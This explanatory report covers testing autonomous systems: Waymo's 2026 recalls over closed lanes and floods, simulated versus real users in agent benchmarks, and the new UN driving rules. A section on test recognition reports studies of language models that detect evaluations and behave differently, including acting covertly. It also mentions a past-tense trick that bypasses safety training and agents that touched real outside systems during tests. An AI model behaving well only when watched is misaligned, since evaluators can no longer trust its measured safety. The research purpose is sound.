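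The patrol was carrying out a *traffic break* to clear debris. In a traffic break, one or more police cars switch on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass and the road ahead empties, as Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. Several officers had to block the Waymo car with their own vehicles before it stayed back with the other traffic, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026).

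On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from running driverless cars on any freeway in California, for testing or rides. Permit rules from April let the department restrict part of a company's operations. It called the freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered zones with workers and equipment. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a DMV spokesman said the new incidents came after "prior restrictions and corrective actions" that followed the events of 18 May.

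To resume driverless freeway rides, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operational design domain (ODD). The company suspended these rides in its other freeway markets on the same day, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. It continued testing on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel, and its driverless service on surface streets continued unchanged.

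Waymo filed two further recalls on 19 November, one concerning closed freeway lanes and the other concerning police who direct traffic by hand. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that each appears to cover 4,488 vehicles, Waymo's whole driverless fleet. The documents for the freeway recall list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, so the problem was wider than the two incidents in the DMV's statement.

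At the end of November 2026, Waymo was still keeping its driverless cars off freeways while it developed a remedy for the closed-lane fault. The California ban was still in force in early December, with no end date.

### Why work zones are hard to list

Testers can easily list the parts of a work zone, such as cones, signs, barriers, parked machines and workers, and could use a covering array to combine them. Listing the ways those parts can be arranged is much harder, and drivers work out where to go from the arrangement.

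| Date in 2026 | Place | Cars | What marked the closure | Latest correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Phoenix | 6 | Signs at ramps | None |
| 18 May | San Francisco Bay Area | 7 | Cones | Changes begun after Phoenix |
| 5 November | US 101 | 3 | Not published | June software |
| 6 November | Interstate 280 | 1 | Police cars | June software |

Cones close a lane only by convention, because a car can drive between them, as seven did in May. The painted lane markings usually remain and lead straight into the closed section. A crew may forget to remove a sign, or a passing truck may knock one over. The markings, signs and cones then conflict, and a human driver decides which to follow partly by guessing what the crew intended.

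Maps help with closures that the road authority has planned and announced, but not if the crew starts early, moves the cones or closes a second lane after an accident. No map can show a traffic break, because the closed stretch of road moves with the police cars.

People also override signs with hand signals. The second November recall followed a collision on 8 May at an intersection where officers were directing traffic. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a Waymo car stopped when an officer signalled it to, but crossing traffic then hid the officer from the car's sensors. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

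The car had recognised the signal and obeyed it. As with the school buses, a test that ended when the car stopped would have missed the failure. The test must continue after the stop, with the officer hidden from the car while the instruction still applies. Waymo began installing a fix in mid-September and finished on 6 November, about six months after the collision.

Engineers can reasonably reply that a car doesn't need to have encountered every layout. A few general rules would cover most of them, including many nobody has thought of: never cross a line of cones, never overtake a police car that is blocking the road, and slow down when the markings conflict. People seem to handle unfamiliar layouts this way. Hogan was confused by the first traffic break he encountered but stayed behind the police car.

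This reply is strong, and it agrees with what the Cruise crash suggested about testing for one general condition instead of a whole chain of events. However, a rule only works if the software recognises when it applies. The June software already had a rule to slow down in a possible construction zone, but that rule doesn't help if the software detects no sign of one. General rules therefore reduce the number of layouts to test, but the many ways a closure can look still need testing.

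### When the failure returns after a correction

Waymo's filing of another recall for closed lanes shows that the June correction was not enough, though it may have had some effect. The filings list 13 entries in about the first six months of public freeway service and 11 incidents in the four and a half months after the return, a little over two a month in both periods. Over the same time, Waymo added freeway service in Miami and Austin and expanded its service area in California. It has not published how many freeway miles its cars drove or how many closures they passed, so the rate per closure could have fallen, stayed the same or risen.

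It is also impossible to tell from the events whether the same fault came back. The June software might have handled the 18 May cone arrangement but failed on a different one in the autumn, or a later release might have undone part of the correction. As with the school bus correction, Waymo has not published its tests, so outsiders can't tell why the tests did not prevent the autumn failures.

Some invented figures illustrate how many tests it might have taken. If the fleet passed 1,000 freeway closures a week, 11 incidents in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November would mean about one failure per 520 closures. By the zero-failure formula, testers need about 1,500 closures without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 500. The closures must all be different, just as trials of a household robot must cover different kitchens.

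The real failures came in groups. All 13 spring entries happened on three days, and the three cars on US 101 drove into the same closure. Cars running the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same cones, so seven entries on one day may be closer to one piece of evidence than to seven.

Waymo stresses that the closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The company called the two recalls "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach" in a statement to Engadget, quoted in *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*.

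The lack of injuries is some evidence of safety, since the cars may still have avoided the people and machines in the zones. But with only 11 incidents, even if they were independent, a record of no collisions would be compatible with a collision in up to 24% of such incidents. Waymo's comparison with human drivers does not help either, because it excludes freeways.

### A flooded road in San Antonio

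Water on the road is another source of variation, and a car can respond wrongly even after detecting it. On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* reports that the flood swept the car away in San Antonio, Texas. Nobody was hurt.

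Slowing down is the right response to a puddle but not to a flood, and the surface of the water looks much the same in both cases. A 2.2-tonne car that covers about 9 square metres of road begins to float when the water is roughly 25 centimetres above its underside, if little leaks in. Cameras and lasers measure the surface well but measure the depth of muddy water poorly, so the software has to infer depth from the shape of the road or the behaviour of other cars.

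Waymo almost certainly considered floods to some extent, since the examples it published from its world model in February included a flooded street. It has not said whether it used such scenes to test the software in the San Antonio car. A generated flood is a useful test only if the simulator also models the water's effect on the car and the test requires the car to stop.

The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed the ODD on the day of the event, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars off fast roads that might flood. This is harder than keeping them off freeways because it requires predicting where roads will flood. In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. This suggests that the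 April limits were not enough.

### The San Francisco power cut

A power cut can affect a whole fleet at once, unlike a flood, which usually catches one car at a time. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and Waymo's robotaxis shut down. The company had to pull its cars from the road because they could not cope without working signals, according to eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*.

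All the cars share the same remote assistance staff. As an invented example, suppose 800 cars are in service and 10 workers each take half a minute to answer a request for help. The workers can then answer 20 requests a minute. On an ordinary day each car requests help once every four hours, which makes about three requests a minute, so hardly any car has to wait.

In a blackout, each car might ask for help after every 10 minutes of driving. If all 800 cars kept moving, they would send 80 questions a minute, four times as many as the workers can answer. Cars would join the queue until the number still moving had fallen to

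cars moving = answers per minute × minutes of driving between questions = 20 × 10 = 200

The other 600 would stand still, and each question would take about 30 minutes to answer.

A test of a single car would not reveal this failure. The car would reach a dark traffic light, send a question to the remote staff, get an answer in half a minute and drive on. Engineers could repeat the test 800 times, one car after another, and it would pass every time. The failure appears only when they simulate the whole fleet with the remote staff, the data network and anything else the cars share. The simulation must also let a robotaxi waiting at a junction block the next one.

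Crash rates don't capture this kind of failure either. A car stopped in an intersection adds no miles and usually hits nobody, but it may delay an ambulance.

Engineers can reduce the problem once they have seen it. In the example, the company could keep all 800 cars moving by hiring four times as many workers or by improving the software so that each car requests help only once every 40 minutes. The cars' shared software and central control also make fixes easier. Waymo applied its flood restrictions to all 3,791 cars on the day of the San Antonio event.

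## Software agents in test environments and in live use

A *software agent* works entirely inside computers, so its tests don't need to imitate wet roads or camera glare. It runs on a language model, a neural network trained on text to generate text. The developer connects the model to tools, such as a web browser or a company database. The model writes a command, reads the result and chooses the next command until it has completed the task. Such agents can repair a bug, book a flight or refund a purchase.

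Testers don't want an unproven agent to change real orders, so they replace the parts of the world it would deal with.

| Part of the world | What replaces it in a test | What this often leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A software project | A copy of the code, frozen at one date | Reviewers' standards, colleagues who change the same code |
| The web | Copied websites on the tester's own computers | Redesigned pages, outages, other companies' systems |
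| A customer | A second language model with written instructions | Unclear requests, mistakes, impatience |

Most tests also end too early to show delayed consequences. If an agent books a hotel for the wrong month, the problem appears when the guest arrives. Code that works now may also make later repairs harder.

The customer is especially hard to simulate, because each customer message depends on what the agent has just written. A recorded conversation would be an open-loop test, with customer messages that stay the same whatever the agent writes, so testers use a second model to play the customer.

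### Simulated customers and real people

*τ-bench* (2024), a well-known benchmark for software agents, has 115 tasks in an online shop and 50 at an airline. The simulated customer receives a goal, such as exchanging a luggage set for the same one in red. The agent receives the shop's rules and access to its database, and has to find out what the customer wants. The agent succeeds if its messages contain all the information the customer asked for and the database ends up in exactly the one correct state (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, *Lost in Simulation*, 2026).

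In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran the same 165 tasks with people playing the customer. They recruited 451 adults in the United States and collected three conversations for each task. They then had 31 language models play the customer. The agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, stayed the same throughout.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable ones. A company relying on the higher figure would expect about 22 failures in 100 conversations and get about 36. Four models trained specifically to imitate users or human conversation gave lower success rates than people did, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in following the task instructions.

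The simulated customers also wrote differently. The table compares people with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model.

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contain a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Propose a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one task, a person and GPT-4o each played a customer who wanted to return an air purifier. The person typed little more than a name and postcode, didn't know which order it was, and took eight messages. GPT-4o wrote full sentences and finished in three messages. A simulated customer who volunteers every detail can make an agent look more competent than it is, just as a simulated driver who always gives way can hide a car's aggressive driving.

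Zhou and colleagues tried to correct this by telling a model to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people, and the model's overall similarity to people fell.

The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. The participants were role-playing, and real customers may be more persistent when their own money is at stake. The researchers also kept only conversations that another language model judged to be good enough role-play. Newer agents may cope better with terse customers than GPT-5.2 did.

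### Errors that cancel in the average

Seshadri and colleagues also compared simulated customers with people, using 18 shop tasks and an agent that ran on GPT-4o. To choose the tasks, they ran every shop task five times with a simulated customer and grouped the tasks by number of successes, from zero to five. They took three tasks from each of the six groups, so the simulated success rate averages 50%.

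With participants in the United States, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time. The two averages are close, but only because large errors cancel out. On the tasks that always failed in simulation, the agent succeeded with people 30.8% of the time. On those that succeeded three times out of five in simulation, it managed only 39.0%. Seshadri and colleagues measure the typical gap with

calibration error = Σ wᵢ × |success with people − success with simulated customers|

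where *wᵢ* is the share of the human conversations at difficulty level *i*. The result was 15.1 percentage points, about three times the difference between the averages.

Chance in the sorting may explain part of this error. A task that succeeds in 20% of simulated runs fails five times in a row about a third of the time, so some tasks in the hardest level were probably easier than they looked.

The agent's success also depended on who was using it. Its success rate was 50.6% with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, for whom the simulation was also less accurate. Participants in India, Kenya and Nigeria had broadly similar success rates to the American participants of the same age. A company therefore needs to know who its customers are before it can predict how often the agent will fail, which is a form of the exposure requirement.

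An agent's score also depends on which model plays the customer. When Seshadri and colleagues changed only that model, the same agent's score on all 115 shop tasks varied from 67.0% to 75.9%. *UserProxyBench* (2026) describes a simulated customer that gives its phone number before the agent asks for it. The agent then skips a step the task was meant to test, and its score may not show this. Some developers also train agents with simulated customers, so an agent may become adapted to how one simulator behaves.

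### Deciding whether the agent succeeded

A tester with a perfectly lifelike simulated customer still has to decide whether the agent did its job. Zhou and colleagues asked their participants after each conversation whether the task had been successful. Participants said it had been in 70.6% of the conversations that the automatic check had marked as failed, and considered 33% of those it had marked as passed unsuccessful or only partly successful.

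Combined with the 63.6% success rate, these figures imply that success rates based on the check and on customers' reports would be similar, at 64% and about 68%, but that the two results would differ for nearly half of the conversations. Some of these differences are legitimate, since an agent may correctly refuse a refund that the shop's rules forbid, and the customer still leaves without the money.

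Tests of programming agents have similar weaknesses. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from open-source software projects. For each one, the agent receives a description of the problem and the code from before a human fixed it. The tester then runs automated tests on the agent's version.

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, compared these results with the judgement of people who maintain such projects. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the pull requests (PRs, or proposed changes) that passed the tests. That estimate allows for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions.

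*Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*, daily.dev's summary of the study, lists reasons for rejection that include poor code quality, damage to other parts of the program and failure to fix the problem itself. A user would immediately notice only the last two. METR also cautions that, unlike human programmers, the agents, which dated from 2024 and 2025, had no chance to revise their work after criticism.

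The tests can also reject correct work. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that at least 59.4% of these problems had faulty tests that rejected working solutions. One test required a specific function name that the task description never mentioned. Another checked repairs to three separate faults, although the description covered only one.

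This amounts to at least 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the whole set, even though three experts had reviewed each problem before it was added. An agent that scores above 84% must have passed some of the faulty tests. It may have memorized the solutions, since OpenAI also found signs that leading models had seen some of the problems and their solutions in training.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The best models' scores on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*. OpenAI then audited SWE-bench Pro for faults too.

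### The evaluation gap

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *evaluation gap* for the finding that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a general-purpose AI system will be in practice. More than 100 experts contributed to the report.

Software agents may perform differently in tests and in live use for at least three reasons. Many benchmarks don't measure the ability they claim to measure. In a multiple-choice test, for example, a model can find shortcuts to the right answer. A good benchmark score also doesn't guarantee good behaviour with real users. And no set of tests can anticipate every failure, because people use these agents in so many ways.

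For the second reason, Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which language models adjusted to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, though their benchmark scores stayed about the same. In another study, models with strong benchmark results still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real medical interactions. For the third, they cite a finding that putting a harmful request in the past tense could get around a model's safety training.

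These examples show that a score can miss a serious fault. Most of them concern models that answer questions, so they are less direct evidence about agents. However, Bengio and colleagues say that tests of agents have similar limitations, and they report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often.

### Models that recognise a test

A language model's training text includes some writing about AI tests, so the model may recognize a test from clues such as an unusually tidy database or a familiar type of question. If it then acts differently, the result may not reflect its behavior in live use, even though the task is realistic. A driverless car's software doesn't normally detect that it is on a test track and drive more carefully there.

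Suppose that a model recognises a share *r* of its tests, misbehaves at a rate *a* when it does, and at a rate *b* when it doesn't. The test will report

r × a + (1 − r) × b

If a model recognises 90% of the tests and behaves perfectly in those, but misbehaves 1% of the time otherwise, its measured misbehaviour rate is 0.1%. The rate in real use could be ten times as high, and running more tests would not correct the error. Tests can also overstate the rate, if a model takes more risks in them because nothing real is at stake.

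*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models recognise tests, using 413 records of tests and 333 of real use. Each model read a record and answered up to five questions, such as whether the conversation was for a practical purpose or an assessment. Its score for the record was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

The researchers summarised the results as an *AUROC*, which is the chance that a randomly chosen test gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones. These results come from asking the models directly, and models may recognise tests less often when unprompted.

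Researchers disagree about what such scores mean. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports an experiment that separated a prompt's format from its context. With the two separated, the best open model (one that anyone can download) scored only 0.622, and one version of Llama 3.1 fell from 0.644 to 0.491, no better than guessing. These models had apparently relied on the usual benchmark format. Testers can change a format fairly easily, but the result may not apply to the more capable models that Li and colleagues tested.

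Researchers also disagree about whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can insert or delete remarks such as "this looks like a test". *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises conflicting results from such experiments. Knecht and colleagues found at most small effects on the answers of open models, while Schoen and colleagues found that the remarks changed how often a model acted covertly. In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) instead adjusted the internal signals associated with test awareness, which changed how models responded to harmful requests.

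These results may be compatible, because deleting a model's remark that it is being tested doesn't necessarily remove the recognition behind it. In all six models examined in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier could separate test prompts from real ones using the network's internal activity. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) therefore treats recognising a test, saying so and acting on it as separate. Knecht's experiments mainly concern what models say, so they are weak evidence that recognition is harmless.

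According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend, because the model appeared to recognise the test.

### Exact copies and gradual release

Software is easier to reproduce for testing than a road or a kitchen. A copied code project contains the same files as the original, whereas a simulator has to estimate physical properties such as surface friction. Testers also have to copy the settings, since some tests in the original SWE-bench could fail because of the operating system or Python version alone. They can then restart from the same state thousands of times and record every command.

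Monitoring an agent after release is also easy, because the developer can log everything it does. A shop could first have a person approve each of the agent's actions, then let it serve 1% of customers without approval, and expand from there. About 125 conversations in each setting are enough to distinguish success rates of 63.6% and 77.8%, according to the formula used for robot arms. A shop with 10,000 conversations a day would collect that many from 1% of its customers in little more than a day, whereas RAND's hypothetical fleet of cars needed years to collect enough data.

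Rare harm still takes much longer to measure. To show with 95% confidence that an agent does something seriously wrong in fewer than one conversation in 10,000, the shop needs about 30,000 conversations without such an event. At 100 a day, that takes 300 days. Someone also has to notice the failures, because live conversations have no predefined correct outcome to check against.

Developers can test a new model before release by taking real conversations, deleting the last reply and having the model write its own. This preserves the way real customers write. However, Li and colleagues found that the style of the model that wrote the original replies still affected the scores, even after they regenerated the last nine messages. The test also can't show how the customer would have responded to the new reply.

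An exact copy of the systems that a developer controls still leaves out the customers, the bank that processes a payment and the other agents that use the same website. In 2026 some agents affected real outside systems during testing, so the boundary of a test environment was itself uncertain.

Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated customers to compare many agents quickly, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the conclusions hold. A developer can also limit the agent's first live tasks to actions that staff can reverse, such as changing a delivery date. Monitoring helps much less with a leaked password than with a wrong delivery date, because someone may already have used the password by the time the leak appears in the log.

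## The 2026 United Nations regulation on automated driving

Because a crash cannot be undone, a regulator has to decide whether a driverless car may go on the road at all. Many countries take their technical rules for cars from a United Nations body, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29). On 24 June 2026, WP.29 adopted its first rules for systems that do the whole driving task. These rules rely much less on fixed tests than car regulation traditionally has.

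### Type approval

Under *type approval*, an authority checks a new model before the manufacturer may sell it, and the approval then covers every vehicle of the same design. Much of the checking consists of tests that the vehicle either passes or fails. In the basic brake test for passenger cars, under UN Regulation No. 13-H, a car travelling at *v* km/h must stop within

distance in metres = 0.1v + 0.006v²

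which is 70 metres from 100 km/h. The first term allows about a third of a second for the brakes to take effect, and the second corresponds to a deceleration of 6.4 metres per second squared. The rules also limit how hard the driver may press the pedal and specify a road with good grip, so two laboratories should get nearly the same result.

Such a test suits brakes because they don't have to decide whether to stop the car, and the few factors that affect them mostly do so gradually. A car that stops within 65 metres from 100 km/h will not need 200 metres from 95 km/h. Engineers can check the main exceptions, such as overheated brakes, with a few extra tests.

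An ADS makes decisions, and a small change in the scene can alter them. Software that stays behind one row of cones may drive through the next. Developers also know exactly what to prepare for in a fixed test, so a pass may mean as little as a high score on the LIBERO robot benchmark. The European Union's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, therefore supplement the tests with documents in which the manufacturer demonstrates that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

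The new UN rules take the same approach. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told WP.29 in March 2026 that the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring in service than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria". The session report appears in *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations.

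### The UN Regulation and the Global Technical Regulation

WP.29 adopted two texts with largely the same technical content because its members belong to two different treaties. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), by lawyers at Covington, describes how the treaties differ. Members of the 1958 Agreement, such as the EU, Japan and South Korea, recognise each other's approvals. Under the 1998 Agreement, which also includes the United States, China and Canada, each country decides whether to turn the agreed texts into law.

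| | UN Regulation No. 185 | Global Technical Regulation No. 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
| Legal effect | Binding on members that apply it | Template for national rules |
| Who reviews the safety case | A type approval authority | An assessor, depending on the country |
| Vehicles | Cars, buses, trucks and small four-wheelers | Passenger and goods vehicles |
| Status | In force around 30 January 2027 at the earliest | Established in June 2026 |

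Members have six months to object to the UN Regulation, according to the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force the same day. This is later than UN News expected, which was about a month after the vote. WP.29 will vote on a guidance document on how to apply both texts in March 2027 at the earliest, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

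The Global Technical Regulation has no date on which it becomes binding. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each member is expected to begin incorporating all or part of it, or to tell WP.29 in writing why it cannot. China has already published a mandatory standard. GlobalAutoRegs reports that it will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later. China's representative had told the UN working group that the country's rules build on the draft global text and add more detailed provisions.

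Both texts cover any system that can do the whole driving task within its ODD, including systems that let the driver look away but may prompt them to take over. Lane keeping and other functions that only assist the driver fall under separate rules.

### What the manufacturer has to show

The manufacturer must show that its ADS is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, which first requires a definition of that driver. A British proposal for the guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), asks manufacturers to explain how they apply the idea and allows several approaches. One is to calculate whether a model driver could have avoided a given crash. At 65 mph, a model driver who reacts in 0.75 seconds travels 22 metres before braking, while one who reacts in 1.5 seconds travels 44 metres and is therefore easier for the ADS to outperform.

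The manufacturer also needs a *safety management system*, the responsibilities and procedures it uses to find hazards, train staff, approve software and respond to incidents. An authority that can't examine every software release can still audit the organisation that does. But auditors can more easily check that a procedure exists than whether it works. In July 2026, experts drafting the guidance proposed replacing a sentence about "effective communication channels" with one about the existence of such channels, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

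This matters most for updates. In October, the Netherlands proposed a similar audited system for managing artificial intelligence, partly to avoid having to approve every updated model again. Without help from the authority, such a system would have to stop updates like Waymo's August 2025 release, which made its cars drive past school buses.

The manufacturer submits a safety case for the vehicle, with evidence from simulation, test tracks and public roads. Under draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs (2026), if the ADS contributed to a collision during testing, the manufacturer must show before approval how it dealt with the causes.

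The assessor then chooses *confirmatory tests*, which may take place inside the ODD, at its edge or outside it. Because the manufacturer doesn't choose these tests, it can't prepare for them as easily as for published tests. Authorities may also ask for demonstrations, audits or more tests, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

These first versions are incomplete. The drafting group listed remote assistance among the topics not yet addressed, although a remote worker's wrong answer sent a Waymo car past a school bus in January. British experts have also found requirements with no instructions for assessing them. Japan has asked how the rules should treat *end-to-end* systems, in which one neural network handles everything from perception to decisions, because investigators may be unable to establish why such a network acted as it did. A successor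 group has until January 2029 to draft amendments.

### Showing that a simulator is credible

A manufacturer can't use simulated results as evidence until it has shown why anyone should trust the simulator. The UN rules on driver-assistance systems, published on EUR-Lex, already have an annex on this question. The UN approach considers what the simulator can do, how accurate it is, whether its calculations are sound, whether its users are competent and whether it suits the system under test. For a closed freeway lane, the manufacturer would go through roughly these steps:

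1. It states what the simulator is for, such as testing whether the car leaves a closed lane in time, in daylight and at up to 65 mph.
2. It assesses how much depends on the result. An error matters more if no track test would reveal it.
3. It records which versions of the models it used, where their data came from and what experience the staff have.
4. It lists the simulator's assumptions and known limits. For example, the cones may always stand upright.
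5. It checks the calculations. A car at 65 mph moves 1.5 metres in a twentieth of a second, so engineers can halve the simulator's time step and see whether the result changes.
6. It repeats some tests physically, in the way that Fremont and colleagues did in California, and compares measures chosen in advance.
7. It allows for the remaining error when it uses the results.

Suppose the simulated car leaves the lane 12 metres before the first cone, but physical tests show that the simulator overestimates this distance by up to 7 metres. The manufacturer can then claim a margin of only 5 metres. If the error were 15 metres, the simulation would not support any margin.

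The manufacturer proposes an accuracy limit for each use, and the assessor accepts or rejects it; no formula sets the limit. The seven steps also can't reveal an influence that both the simulator and the physical tests left out, such as glare from a police car's lights on a wet road.

### One claim about closed lanes

The following invented figures show how a safety case might support the claim that a car stays out of temporarily closed freeway lanes.

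| Stage | What the manufacturer can measure | What someone has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| ODD | Speed, rainfall, light | What counts as a closed lane |
| Scenarios | 400 of 400 listed layouts tested | Whether the list is complete enough |
| Simulation | 10 entries in 20,000 runs | Whether the simulator is credible for this use |
| Track | No entries in 60 runs | Whether the 60 layouts resemble real ones |
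| Public roads | No entries at 600 closures | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Monitoring | Entries per closure passed | How many are too many |

Deciding what counts as a closed lane takes judgement. A lane behind cones clearly counts, but the stretch of road that police keep clear in a traffic break may not. Draft guidance helps with traffic breaks because it lists an order not to overtake as an example of an instruction from police or other officials, and allows such instructions to be given with lights. The manufacturer could also exclude construction zones from the ODD, but the car would still have to recognise them to stay out.

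In May 2026, the group Sentient Futures proposed that the rules count animals as road users. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) reports that some experts then asked whether cars would have to respond to insects. The experts put off deciding whether the definition should include animals, though the draft already listed animal behaviours in as much detail as pedestrian behaviours.

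A score of 400 out of 400 layouts does not show how a system will perform on a layout missing from the list. The European Commission proposed guidance under which manufacturers would document coverage by operating environment, driving skills, scenario types and traffic rules together, because none of these is enough alone. It also proposed removing references to statistical methods for choosing the number of users in tests of how the system falls back when something goes wrong. Manufacturers would instead explain their choice of scenarios and the overall number of tests. This is more flexible than a fixed sample size, but the assessor would have to judge an explanation where a calculation might have been possible.

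The simulated failure rate is one in 2,000, whereas 60 track runs without a failure are compatible with a rate of up to 4.9%. The 600 closures on public roads lower that limit to about one in 200, if they are a fair sample. A fleet that passed 1,000 closures a week could still enter five of them. Only the simulation supports a lower figure, so the safety case depends on the simulator's credibility for any claim of a failure rate below one in 200.

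Even the road result requires some judgement. A test driver who sees the car heading for the cones will take over, and the manufacturer then has to estimate what the car would have done otherwise. If the manufacturer assumes the car was about to turn away, it leaves the event out of the count.

### Monitoring after approval

The rules require manufacturers to watch how their systems perform in service and report safety problems, and vehicles must store the relevant data. For closed lanes, the useful figure is

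rate of entry = closures entered / closures encountered

A car that fails to recognise a closure will probably not record either number. The manufacturer would have to compare the car's route with the road authority's list of closures, or rely on police and witnesses.

Events without a crash are also easy to miss. Two industry associations say that some reporting thresholds are based on the triggers that make a vehicle's crash recorder save data. A car rolling gently between two cones would not set off such a trigger, even if it were heading for a worker.

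Manufacturers can look for warning signs as well as crashes. In October 2026, the European Commission presented research on possible warning signs, using recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. A randomly chosen crash scored as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving 88% of the time when measured by distance to the vehicle ahead, and 83% of the time when measured by time remaining before a collision. These results are useful for crashes in traffic, but neither measure would indicate danger in an empty closed lane, because there is no vehicle ahead.

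Someone also has to decide when the reports amount to a serious problem. SAE, an engineering standards body, proposed treating a fault in service as an unreasonable risk only if an analysis of its frequency and severity within the ODD shows that it is. This prevents overreaction to a single minor event, but it works less well for rare faults. For example, Waymo's eleven autumn entries into closed lanes hurt nobody, but they don't show how severe the next one might be.

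### Other national schemes

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards and can sell them without prior approval. Those standards cover parts such as brakes and airbags, and as of May 2026 no federal safety rule for ADS was in force. NHTSA can investigate defects and seek a recall, but it mostly does so after something has gone wrong. It is also preparing voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on work zones and remote assistance, and will take comments until at least July 2027.

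California also requires a permit from its Department of Motor Vehicles. In October 2023, the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits. The rules of April 2026 let it restrict only part of a company's operations instead, as it did with Waymo's freeway driving. This makes it easier for the department to act early, because less is at stake.

The EU has had type approval for fully automated vehicles since 2022, and Inside Global Tech expects it to incorporate the UN Regulation soon. Britain passed its Automated Vehicles Act in 2024 but still has to write much of the detailed law, according to Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation*. The act provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to find their causes, not to assign blame. They could give a regulator evidence that doesn't come from the manufacturer.

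### Dynamic certification

Bakirtzis, Carr, Danks and Topcu propose that approval should normally be partial and open to change. Under their *dynamic certification*, a regulator permits specific uses in specific contexts, adding combinations as evidence accumulates and removing them if new evidence counts against them. California's treatment of Waymo at the end of November 2026 fits this approach, although the state does not use the term.

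| Use | Context | Permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying passengers without a driver | City streets | Yes |
| Carrying passengers without a driver | Freeways | No |
| Testing with staff behind the wheel | Freeways | Yes |

Testing under the third pair can produce evidence for restoring the second. Waymo's cars can encounter real closures while a trained person is ready to take over, and the company could then run driverless tests on short stretches before it carries passengers again. Waymo doesn't have to anticipate everything, but each step has to be safe enough for the people exposed to it.

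A pair is useful only if the car can tell which context it is in. Maps show where a city street becomes a freeway, but the point where a wet road becomes dangerously flooded may shift within minutes.

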